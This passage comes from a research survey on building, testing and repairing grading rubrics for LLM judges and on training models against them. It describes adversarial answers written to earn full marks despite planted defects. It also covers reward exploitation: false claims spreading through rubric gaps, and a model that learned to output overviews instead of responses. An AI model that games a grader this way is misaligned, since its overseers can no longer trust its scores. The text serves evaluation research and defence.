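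GPT-4o's gain of 17.7 points on JudgeBench depends heavily on sample responses from Gemini. With whitened weights, accuracy was 72.4% when all the samples came from Gemini, 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o, and 60.3% when they came from a mix of GPT-4o and Llama 8B. Gemini's samples may simply reveal correct answers that GPT-4o wouldn't have found. Stopping after 15 rejections was also the best of four settings tried on JudgeBench itself, which inflates the result a little, though scores with whitened weights varied by less than two points across those settings.

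Sun and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. It scored 57.6%, compared with 55.2% with no rubric and 59.0% with criteria the judge wrote in one step. They were testing it as a rival to their own method and did not have the original code, so their version may be weaker than the original. Their version required about 238 verdicts on sample responses for each prompt before grading any test responses.

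### What the misalignment filter can't see

The misalignment filter replaces human judgment. GPT-4o's responses are usually better than Llama 3 8B's, so a criterion on which Llama does better probably rewards the wrong thing. The filter deletes criteria with a negative strong-weak gap (the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's). The pass rates below are invented.

| Criterion | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap | Outcome |
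|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to refrigerate the rice within two hours | 95% | 60% | +35 | Kept |
| Repeats the question before answering it | 10% | 40% | −30 | Rightly deleted |
| Does not claim that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter | 70% | 70% | 0 | Kept |
| Does not cite a study that doesn't exist | 80% | 95% | −15 | Wrongly deleted |

Both models make the false claim about reheating equally often, so the gap in pass rates for that criterion is zero. The filter keeps the criterion, but it would also keep a worthless one with equal pass rates. The filter can't detect a failure that both models share, and a stricter version that required a positive gap would remove the criterion that tests for it.

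The stronger model cites nonexistent studies more often, perhaps because it writes more detailed answers with more citations. The criterion that catches this failure therefore has a negative gap, and the filter deletes it. This is an inference from how the rule works, since Shen and colleagues don't test the filter separately in their ablations. They acknowledge that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal, and suggest switching it off in such cases, exempting certain criteria or checking against several strong models. Using several models would help with a failure that only one of them has, but not with one they all share.

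In the GPT-4o experiments, the same model wrote the criteria, judged the responses and served as the stronger model in the filter. Even if GPT-4o managed to write a criterion that penalized one of its own characteristic failures, the filter could delete it. A developer worried about a rubric writer's blind spots should at least read the criteria that this filter rejects.

Chance can also cause wrong deletions. Sun and colleagues' version deletes a criterion if the weaker model's response passes it and the stronger model's response fails it. If each model supplies one response, a sound criterion that the stronger model passes 80% of the time and the weaker model passes 50% of the time would have a 10% chance of being deleted.

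*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests how following a criterion changes a response, instead of ranking models. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. A model writes a response that complies, then a minimally edited copy that doesn't. This comparison alone is unreliable, because the edit may make the copy worse by removing all the reasoning. The system therefore also writes the best response it can that breaks the rule, such as one noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and edits it to comply. If the edit doesn't improve the response, the criterion is unnecessary. The system accepts a criterion only if the compliant response is better in both comparisons.

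To test the approach, Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked models to identify the better rubric. On HealthBench, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was right 15% of the time when it read the rubrics and 76% when it compared responses written to satisfy them. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 40% and 91%. Reading criteria is evidently a poor way to find harmful ones. But comparing responses works only if the model can identify the better one. For example, a model that wrongly judges old rice safe after reheating will not rate a response higher for omitting that claim, and may reject a criterion that penalizes the claim.

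### Training a model to write criteria

With preference labels, researchers can estimate which criteria pick the better response instead of guessing from the reputation of two models. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to build training data for a rubric writer. A model reads a prompt with responses ranked from best to worst and writes criteria that explain the ranking. The criteria include hard rules, which state what the user asked for, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and principles, which describe more general qualities, such as a consistent tone. The same model then uses its rubric to judge pairs of the responses, and a pair enters the training data only if the verdict matches the label.

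Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. Across ten test sets, the two models averaged 70.1%, compared with 57.7% when the original Qwen3-8B did both jobs. Because they trained the judge as well, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better criteria.

Some of the labels came from models instead of people. Reward models ranked the responses to science and medical prompts, for example. Checking a rubric against the labels doesn't correct mistakes in them. If the label favors a long answer merely for its length, a criterion that demands thorough detail will pass the check.

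*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a system that alternates between training the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed and training the writer while the judge stays fixed. The writer gets a reward of 1 when the judge, using the writer's rubric, picks the preferred response, and 0 otherwise. The judge gets the same reward, plus another for addressing every criterion in the required format.

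On the same ten test sets, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%. Training the writer before the judge reduced this to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues argue that the writer's training signal is noisier because each new rubric changes the chance of a correct verdict, so it helps to have a competent judge first.

The model that writes the rubric is given only the prompt, so the rubric can't reveal to the judge which response to choose. But the reward, like preference accuracy, barely changes when the rubric lacks a criterion for a rare failure. Learning what the labels usually favor can raise the reward far more.

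This may be one reason why Rubric-ARM does badly on RubricBench, where the usual signs of quality are often misleading. Sun and colleagues measured its score at 48.6%. When GPT-OSS-120B judged with Rubric-ARM's criteria, it scored 52.0%, lower than with no rubric, and was right on only 25% of the safety pairs. The model that writes Rubric-ARM's rubrics is small, and a larger one trained in the same way might do better.

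### Preferences from experts on research reports

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on a single kind of task, writing long research reports. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three people judging each pair. For every question, the researchers kept only the two best reports from a larger set, which made the choices hard.

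The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write criteria for each question. The model gained a point if its rubric gave the preferred report the higher score and lost a point if it didn't. A judge model also rated the rubric for coherence, coverage and relevance, and badly formatted rubrics were penalized. The table shows preference accuracy on the tenth of the pairs they held out.

| Source of the criteria | Preference accuracy |
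|---|---|
| People, one general rubric for all questions | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompted | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for the judge model's rating | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for matching preferences | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both rewards | 65.7% |

GPT-5 reached 59.9% by comparing the reports directly, and having it write its own criteria raised that by less than a point. Training on preferences helped more. The best result got about 28 more pairs right than GPT-5's criteria did, on a test set of roughly 565. Adding the judge model's rating to the preferences gained only about five pairs, which could easily be chance.

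A better rubric writer could exceed 71.4% accuracy, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit because any two experts agreed on that share of the pairs. The test labels are majority votes, which are more stable than one person's opinion. All the experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and if the rest were two-to-one splits, the average expert matched the majority about 86% of the time, counting their own vote. An accuracy of 65.7% is therefore further from the limit than it looks.

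Preference labels can also improve the instructions for writing criteria, without training the judge. Jia and colleagues used them to refine the general guideline from which their system writes new criteria for every pair of responses. A model proposes additions, deletions and changes to the guideline, and a judge tests each version on about 2,000 labeled pairs. The model that proposes the edits is given only the overall accuracy, not the pairs, which makes it harder to tailor the guideline to particular examples. People then study the errors and add guidance for specific fields. Developers can read and correct the resulting guideline, unlike the weights of a trained rubric writer.

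### A shared bank of criteria

Sun and colleagues' method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns a bank of 1,024 criteria from preference data and selects six for each prompt, rather than writing new ones. GPT-OSS-120B proposes the criteria by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one and describing what the preferred one does better.

To compare responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$, the system computes a margin:

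$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_k \alpha_k(x)\, w_k\, z_k(x,a,b)$$

Here $z_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$. It is positive if $a$ does better and negative if $b$ does, and it ranges from −1.25 to 1.25. The weight $w_k$ is the criterion's general importance, which is the same for every prompt. The selector $\alpha_k(x)$ is a small network that estimates the criterion's relevance to the prompt from the prompt's words. It returns exactly zero for most criteria.

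Training adjusts the selector and the weights to maximize the margin in favor of the preferred response. The system then looks for pairs that it got wrong or only narrowly right. Sun and colleagues call these support pairs, after the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the cases nearest to it. For each support pair, a model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The system uses the support pairs and the new responses to generate more criteria, and it prunes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. It runs three rounds of this process.

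With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the bank reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, nearly matching human-written criteria. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when all six selected criteria counted equally, but only to 73.5% when the contrastive instruction was replaced with an ordinary one about what makes a good response. In this system, the learned weights therefore improved accuracy more than the contrastive instruction did. With four other judges, the bank's accuracy ranged from 77.4% to 82.4%.

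### How far to trust the 82.8%

The bank was learned from HelpSteer3, one of Zhang and colleagues' sources for RubricBench, so the bank and the benchmark may share labeling habits as well as text. Sun and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words or similar units with one of their test benchmarks. This removed 4.86% of the 38,459 examples and left 36,591. The check should catch copied text but not paraphrases, and a short prompt, such as RubricBench's nine-word savings question, may have no run of 13 to match.

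Results on other benchmarks do little to settle the matter. The bank's criteria added 27.6 points on RubricBench but only 0.2 points on average across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where the same judge averaged 87.0% without a rubric. That may simply be because a judge at 87% has much less room to improve. The bank also did slightly better than human-written criteria on RubricBench pairs based on MBPP and GPQA, where shared taste should matter less because the questions have checkable answers.

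Code and science make up nearly half of RubricBench, and the bank raised accuracy on them from about 60% to about 83%. Yet the selector almost never chose criteria about code or science, which account for only 34 of 45,693 recorded selections, so the improvement must have come from more general criteria. A single criterion per prompt was enough for 81.5% accuracy. Perhaps a judge with enough knowledge only needs a criterion that names the right quality. Or the selector may have learned which kind of response tends to be labeled as better for each kind of prompt. Training the bank on preferences from a source unrelated to RubricBench would help distinguish these explanations.

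The bank is weakest on safety, where it scored 83.8% against 92.5% for human-written criteria. That is a difference of only about seven pairs, but the bank also scored lower than the judge without a rubric on the safety categories of RewardBench (82.8% against 91.4%) and RewardBench 2 (72.4% against 83.3%). Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of pairs in HelpSteer3 that involve refusals.

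The bank also lacks some basic criteria. In one RubricBench example, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement for graduate school. One response supplied the revised text and the other gave four bullet points of advice. Grading with the bank's criteria favored the advice for its clear structure, because none of them covered whether the response had done what the user wanted. In another example, a user pasted 29 numbers without saying what they were for. The human-written rubric had a criterion for asking for clarification when context is missing. The bank had no such criterion, and grading with it favored a confident calculation.

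## Finding missing criteria through adversarial responses and expert review

Filtering and weighting cannot add missing criteria to a rubric. Sun and colleagues' bank had no criterion about asking for clarification, so no choice of weights would have helped it with the 29 pasted numbers. One way to find a missing criterion is for a model or a person to write a poor response that meets every current criterion, work out what is wrong with it, and add a criterion that it fails.

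For the rice question, the attacker might write an answer that meets all four criteria but adds that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter. The answer gets full marks despite this false claim, which shows that the rubric lacks a criterion to penalize it.

### Attack and repair

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this idea in a system called RubricArmor. It starts with a rubric written from the prompt alone and repeats four steps:

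1. An attacker reads the prompt and the rubric, writes a complete answer and names its defect. The judge then grades the answer. If it falls short of full marks, the attacker can use the judge's feedback to revise it.
2. A quality judge reads the prompt, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the score. It decides whether the defect is really there and whether it does substantial harm.
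3. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
4. The judge grades the same answer again, and it must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer checks that it fails because of the defect, and that the new rubric still accepts other valid answers.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair.

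Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini judged. Average preference accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, with gains on all nine sets. *Chasing the Tail*, the best rival method, reached 74.0%. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the attack. Chat-Hard is a RewardBench set in which the worse response departs subtly from the instruction.

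| Attack step | Average of nine sets | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Describes possible defects without writing an answer | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| Writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate or confirmed defect | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Writes a flawed answer and confirms the defect | 77.1% | 78.7% |

Describing defects without writing an answer amounts to asking the model to criticize its own rubric. On Chat-Hard this did more harm than good, probably because some of the defects weren't real and the repaired rubrics penalized good answers. The third version leaves out both the deliberate defect and the confirmation, so the results don't show which of them matters more.

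Models also do badly at finding planted faults by reading a rubric. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 human-written rubrics in eight ways, such as deleting half the criteria. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier was right on 75% of the damaged rubrics, but it measured how each one differed from its undamaged original, which a developer wouldn't have.

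On JudgeBench, RubricArmor's rubrics grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on average, so most repairs must have sharpened or replaced existing criteria instead of adding new ones. In one of the paper's examples, the first rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't include the correct one, so a wrong definition gets full marks. The repaired rubric includes the correct definition.

This may explain much of the gain on JudgeBench, where the better response is the correct one. A criterion that states the right answer makes judging easy, and each round gives the rubric writer another chance to find that answer. When GLM-5.1 wrote the rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini judged 85.4% of the JudgeBench pairs correctly before any repair, and the loop added only 0.9 points. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the writer, accuracy started at 62.1% and the loop added 11.5 points. With the other three writers,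 it added between 3 and 8 points.

The comparison also doesn't include a judge without a rubric. Judges are often less accurate with a rubric written from the prompt alone than with no rubric, so part of the seven-point gain may only make up for accuracy lost to the first rubric.

### Probing for defects and omissions

Rubricon, the pipeline of Tkachenko and colleagues, combines attacks with several other checks. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics for a prompt after reading sample responses of its own. GPT-5 mini grades those samples and some by Llama 3.1 8B under each draft, and the draft with the largest average strong-weak gap goes forward. The pipeline then makes five changes to it:

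- Gap filling adds criteria from the four rejected drafts if they test something new.
- The prompt check breaks the user's request into separate requirements and adds a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't cover.
- Negative probing has GPT-5.1 write the weakest plausible answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer that can't see the rubric lists the answer's faults, and another call turns them into criteria.
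- Completeness probing works in the same way, but starts from the best answer the model can write to the rubric and asks what is still missing.
- Pruning deletes criteria with a strong-weak gap below −10 percentage points, and criteria that a model thinks an evasive or weak answer could meet.

Tkachenko and colleagues compared the resulting rubrics with expert rubrics from four benchmarks covering professional, consumer and health questions. For each task, they scored the same eight responses with both rubrics and measured the rank correlation between the scores. The table shows the average correlation across the four benchmarks over the course of the first round.

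| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting (average of five) | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selecting a draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap filling | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt check | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

A second round of adding and pruning criteria raised the correlation to 0.428, with about 32 criteria per rubric. The best competing method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, reached 0.393.

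Negative probing accounted for more than half of the first round's improvement, and pruning for most of the rest. The prompt check added less than one criterion per rubric and didn't change the average. GPT-5.1's drafts evidently covered what users explicitly asked for, so the missing criteria had to come from somewhere other than the prompt's wording.

How much each step contributes is uncertain. Negative probing helped most on PRBench, the legal and financial benchmark, where it raised the correlation from 0.417 to 0.471. Pruning's largest gain came on a benchmark with only 28 tasks, and on the consumer questions it lowered the correlation from 0.376 to 0.354. The rubric writer also received an expert's step-by-step reasoning for every PRBench task and a human-written answer for every health question, so the results don't show how well Rubricon works from prompts alone.

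Pooling all five drafts, duplicates included, gave a correlation of 0.402, almost as high as one full round of Rubricon, but the pooled rubrics averaged 103 criteria. The pipeline's main advantage over pooling is therefore a much shorter list, which takes less work to apply and is short enough for an expert to realistically check.

### What a correlation of 0.43 is good for

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, Rubricon's rank correlation of 0.43 means that its rubrics and the expert rubrics put about 65% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The first drafts' correlation of 0.359 corresponds to two or three percentage points less. A developer who uses a Rubricon rubric to choose the better of two answers to the same question will disagree with the expert rubric about a third of the time.

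Comparing two models over hundreds of questions is a more reasonable use, because many of the disagreements will cancel out unless the rubrics consistently reward something the experts don't value, such as cautious phrasing.

A perfect correlation isn't a realistic target either. The clinicians' rubrics in Shah and colleagues' study agreed only moderately, with a median Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.57. Rubricon's result corresponds to a tau of about 0.3. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a second expert's rubric would probably also fall well short of a perfect correlation. Mistakes by the judge lower the correlation further.

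On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the response that people preferred in 59.8% of comparisons, against 59.3% for a coding agent that wrote rubrics in its own way. The difference is well within the margin of error. Both figures exclude comparisons where the two responses scored close together, which were about half of all comparisons for Rubricon.

One aim of the evaluation was to see whether rubrics still work on models newer than the one that wrote them. The eight responses for each task included some by GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all newer than GPT-5.1. But they also included one by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report a separate correlation for the newer models, so rubrics that only separated weak models from strong ones could do fairly well on this test.

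### What pruning removes

One of the paper's worked examples shows why pruning helps and what it costs. A user writes that a friend ate peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is turning pale, and asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". The first draft's correlation with the physicians' rubric was 0.613. After the additions it fell to 0.420, partly because of a new criterion against stating with certainty that the friend has anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. That criterion penalized Claude Sonnet 4.6 for naming the condition outright and rewarded Gemini 2.5 Flash for writing "could be". The physicians' rubric scored Claude's answer higher. Pruning removed this criterion and six others, and the correlation rose to 0.925. (With only eight responses, a few changes of order can move the figure a long way.)

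All seven deleted criteria begin with "Does not". They include criteria against reassuring the user that the situation is manageable at home and against driving to the hospital when an ambulance is available. The pipeline classed these as shallow because an answer can meet a prohibition by not mentioning the subject. Tkachenko and colleagues add that future models are unlikely to make such mistakes and that no rubric can list every possible mistake.

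That argument is fair if the aim is to rank typical answers, but a criterion against a rare and dangerous mistake will nearly always look shallow by this test. "Does not claim that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter" would probably fail too, because an answer that never mentions reheating meets it. Some prohibitions do pass, as several did in the paper's other example, but a developer who cares about rare errors should read the criteria that fail before discarding them.

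Rubricon's probes are also less likely than RubricArmor's to produce the rice criterion. Rubricon's reviewers look mainly for information that an answer omits or treats vaguely, and they are instructed to ignore caveats about situations the user didn't describe. RubricArmor's attacker can use any serious defect, including a false statement about something the user didn't ask. One example in the RubricArmor paper is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places it in Asia.

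### When one model does every job

In RubricArmor's main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubric, attacked it, confirmed the defects, and made and reviewed the repairs. GPT-5.1 did the equivalent jobs in Rubricon. Hiding the rubric keeps the reviewer from deferring to the existing criteria, but doesn't give the reviewer any new knowledge.

Suppose the model wrongly treats old rice as safe once it is reheated, so its rubric has no criterion against that claim. When the same model writes attack answers, it has no reason to include the claim as a deliberate defect. If the claim appears in one anyway, the model does not flag it at the confirmation step. The loop then runs out of successful attacks and stops, as it would if the rubric were complete. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric, but this kind of mistake leaves no trace there.

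The gains from both systems suggest that models know many of the criteria they omit. A model often recognizes a defect in a finished answer even though it didn't think of the criterion beforehand, much as models judged single words more accurately than they listed them. Self-run probing can recover these criteria, but it can't be expected to supply ones the model doesn't know.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to say so. One task asks for the probability, as a single percentage, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the documents report no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials exist. An answer that gave this figure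 scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36. The false inference is in the rubric itself, so a model that repeats it when reviewing the rubric would find nothing to repair.

In this benchmark, Claude Opus 5 writes an adversarial answer to each rubric, then checks whether that answer violates the task's list of permitted and prohibited claims. A rubric fails if a violating answer scores at least as high as the honest answer. Rubrics written by eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model. On 45 tasks chosen for being hard, they failed on 36% to 98%.

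Some of these failures are due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, some rubrics failed and others held up on 27 of the tasks. On those 27, the model could write a rubric that resisted at least one attack, so more drafts or more probing might help.

Qin and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on which model confirms the defect. They took 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and attack answers written by GPT-5.5, kept the scores fixed, and changed only the checker. Claude Opus 5 judged that 15 of the rubrics had failed, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 34 had, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that 30 had. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each flagged all 15 of the attacks that Opus flagged.

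The model that wrote the rubrics therefore found at most half as many failures as the others did, which is what a shared blind spot would produce. But Opus may just be stricter about what counts as a violation. In a separate check, people agreed with the benchmark's verdicts on 38 of 40 answers, which is some evidence that its usual checker, an Opus model, is fairly accurate and that the other two flag too much. Qin and colleagues leave open which checker was right. It would help to have all three also check attacks on rubrics written by GPT-5.6 Sol. If Opus still found far fewer failures than the others, the cause would more likely be its strictness than a shared blind spot.

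Until someone runs that test, using another company's model for the confirmation step is a sensible precaution. It adds little work, though a person should look at the cases where the two models disagree.

### Bringing in outside knowledge

A second model may share the first one's mistake, so adding facts from an outside source is more dependable. When Qin and colleagues used rubrics that followed their lists of permitted and prohibited claims, none of the 45 failed. This result follows partly from the setup, since the same lists define what counts as a violation, but it does show that a judge can apply such a list to answers designed to beat it. The lists took considerable work to make. Qin and colleagues drafted them from retrieved sources, ran an automated audit, and had one author inspect all 169.

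A general instruction that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalize overclaiming had less effect. The failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be due to chance, and even that is doubtful after allowing for three comparisons.

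More specific help can work better. Farrow and colleagues caught many of the medical errors they had planted, using criteria for known error types and a search-based check of each answer's claims. However, their list of error types matched the errors they had planted. A system like RubricArmor could also give its quality judge search results, so that the confirmation step no longer relies on the model's memory.

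Expert answers are another outside source. In *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026), a criterion earns a high score if an expert's reference answer meets it and other answers don't. The system then trains a model to satisfy the current rubrics and uses that model's answers as new, harder cases. One question concerned a man whose blocked large artery had caused five hours of stroke symptoms. The trained model's answer was detailed and plausible, but it didn't make clear why removing the clot mechanically was better than dissolving it with a drug that generally works best within about 4.5 hours. The reference answer did, and the system added a criterion for comparing the recommended treatment with the alternatives.

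But before that addition, the highest-scoring criteria also included avoiding markdown and writing a single paragraph, presumably because the experts had written their reference answers that way. Tkachenko and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried having a model compare responses with an expert's answer. The resulting criteria required the expert's particular choices, so the team left this step out.

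### Experts who edit a generated draft

Many developers would rather have an expert correct a generated rubric than write one from scratch. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend this and say it saves an enormous amount of time, but they didn't measure how much.

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 software bugs from the bug report and the accepted fix. One developer edited each draft and a second checked the edits. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, with a median edit equal to 14% of the draft's length. They deleted material from 39 rubrics, reworded parts of 14 and added something to only three.

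Most deletions removed unnecessary demands. Others removed false explanations of the bug or requirements that only the accepted fix would meet. Gemini then judged 115 proposed fixes with the draft rubrics and with the edited ones. The counts in the last two rows below are calculated from the rates Shi and colleagues report.

| | Draft rubrics | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) | 0.38 | 0.57 |
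| Valid fixes accepted, out of 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid fixes accepted, out of 71 | about 19 | 22 |

Editing the rubrics helped with only one kind of error. The judge stopped rejecting good fixes for breaking needless rules, but it accepted slightly more bad fixes than before, as expected when experts remove wrong criteria and add almost none. The agreement figures also somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy, because the people who labeled the fixes used the edited rubrics too. If a rubric lacked a requirement, the people and the judge could both overlook it and still agree.

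The developers deleted the demand that "changes must be minimal" because they considered it unnecessary, and this seems to have caused problems. The judge and the people later disagreed about 25 fixes, and nine of these disagreements were over unnecessary changes to the code. Shi and colleagues now suggest a universal rule that makes any fix with unnecessary changes invalid.

The developers may have made few additions because the drafts were already nearly complete. The model had seen the accepted fix, and Shi and colleagues take the edits as a sign that it includes too much rather than too little. Alternatively, the developers may have anchored on the drafts, checking the listed criteria without looking for missing ones. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody wrote an independent rubric for the same bugs.

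An earlier part of the study shows how strongly a rubric affects its user's verdicts. Three of the researchers judged 52 fixes, each using their own rubric, and their agreement was low (Fleiss's kappa of 0.31). When two people used the same rubric, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person judged the fixes twice, first with their own rubric and then with a colleague's, the kappa between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. People who follow a rubric this closely when grading might also accept its scope when editing it, though editing is a different task.

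To measure anchoring, researchers could remove an important criterion from some drafts and compare how often editors restore it with how often experts include it when they start from a blank page. Timing both groups would also show how much work a draft saves. Shi and colleagues plan to compare the time and effort of editing with that of grading the fixes by hand, rather than with writing from scratch. An expert can reduce the risk of anchoring by noting the main requirements before opening the draft.

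Experts can also test a rubric by simulating attempts at the task. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics, and six people revised them and then exchanged them for a second review. The reviewers simulated complete, partial and failed attempts to check whether the scores made sense. A bad attempt that gets full marks reveals a gap that is easy to miss when reading the criteria. Even with generated drafts, the work took about 150 hours.

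A model's revisions can make an expert's rubric worse. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research tasks, a model rewrote the experts' criteria with extra qualifications and examples, and agreement between human and model judges fell by 15% to 20%. Adding a few brief examples to each criterion raised agreement by 3% to 4%. Han and Kim found little effect when a newer model clarified existing criteria, so the harm may depend on how freely the model elaborates.

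Models may be more useful to experts as a source of suggestions. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compared pairs of real responses and proposed criteria that the human-written rubrics lacked. Some required claims to rest on evidence, and one penalized answers that list too many details, a tactic that can earn points under a long rubric. An expert could review each suggestion alongside the responses that prompted it, then accept or reject it.

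## What happens when models are trained against generated criteria

A gap in a rubric does limited harm when developers use the rubric only to grade responses. If they also use the grades to train a model, training shifts the model toward responses that earn higher grades, and a mistake the rubric misses can become common even if it was rare when the rubric was written.

### How a score becomes a reward

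Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often 16, and a judge scores each one with the rubric. The score $R_i$ of response $i$ then becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only score differences within the group affect training, so a criterion that all 16 responses meet, or all 16 fail, provides no training signal.

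Suppose a grader applies the four-criterion rice rubric to 16 responses. All 16 include the two-hour rule and stay under 150 words, none includes how long the rice keeps, and four include reheating instructions. Those four score 0.75 and the other 12 score 0.50, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. One of the four also contains the false claim that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter. No criterion covers that claim, so the response still gets +1.73, and training reinforces the claim along with the rest of the response.

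Eventually all the responses explain reheating. If a quarter of the explanations still contain the false claim, the claim now appears in 25% of responses instead of 6%, even though the rubric never rewarded it. The claim would spread further if it made the explanation look more complete to the judge.

### The first results

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics using reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. In the best version, the judge received the whole rubric and gave each response one mark from 1 to 10. Training with the rubric led to scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, than training with a judge that had no rubric.

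That comparison gives the rubric an advantage, because the plain judge had no reference answer. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
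| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric generated without a reference answer was about as useful as giving the judge a reference answer, and one generated with a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the main results, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that judge accepts. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

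In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on fixed pairs of its own responses. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a larger Qwen model scored them against a generated checklist, with programs checking items such as keyword requirements. The team kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and trained the smaller model to favor the higher-scoring response. Because the pairs stayed fixed, the model had less chance to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses than it would under GRPO.

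Training with checklists raised the average score on IFEval, where programs check the answers, from 77.3 to 78.6, while training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 75.2. On InFoBench, training with checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, and training without them lowered it to 76.1. Checklists were the only source of feedback that improved scores on all five of the study's benchmarks, though one specially trained reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

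In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The checklists evidently had no item against this, and Viswanathan and colleagues discovered the omission only because training made the behavior visible. They then added to every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the response address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

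### Training with refined rubrics

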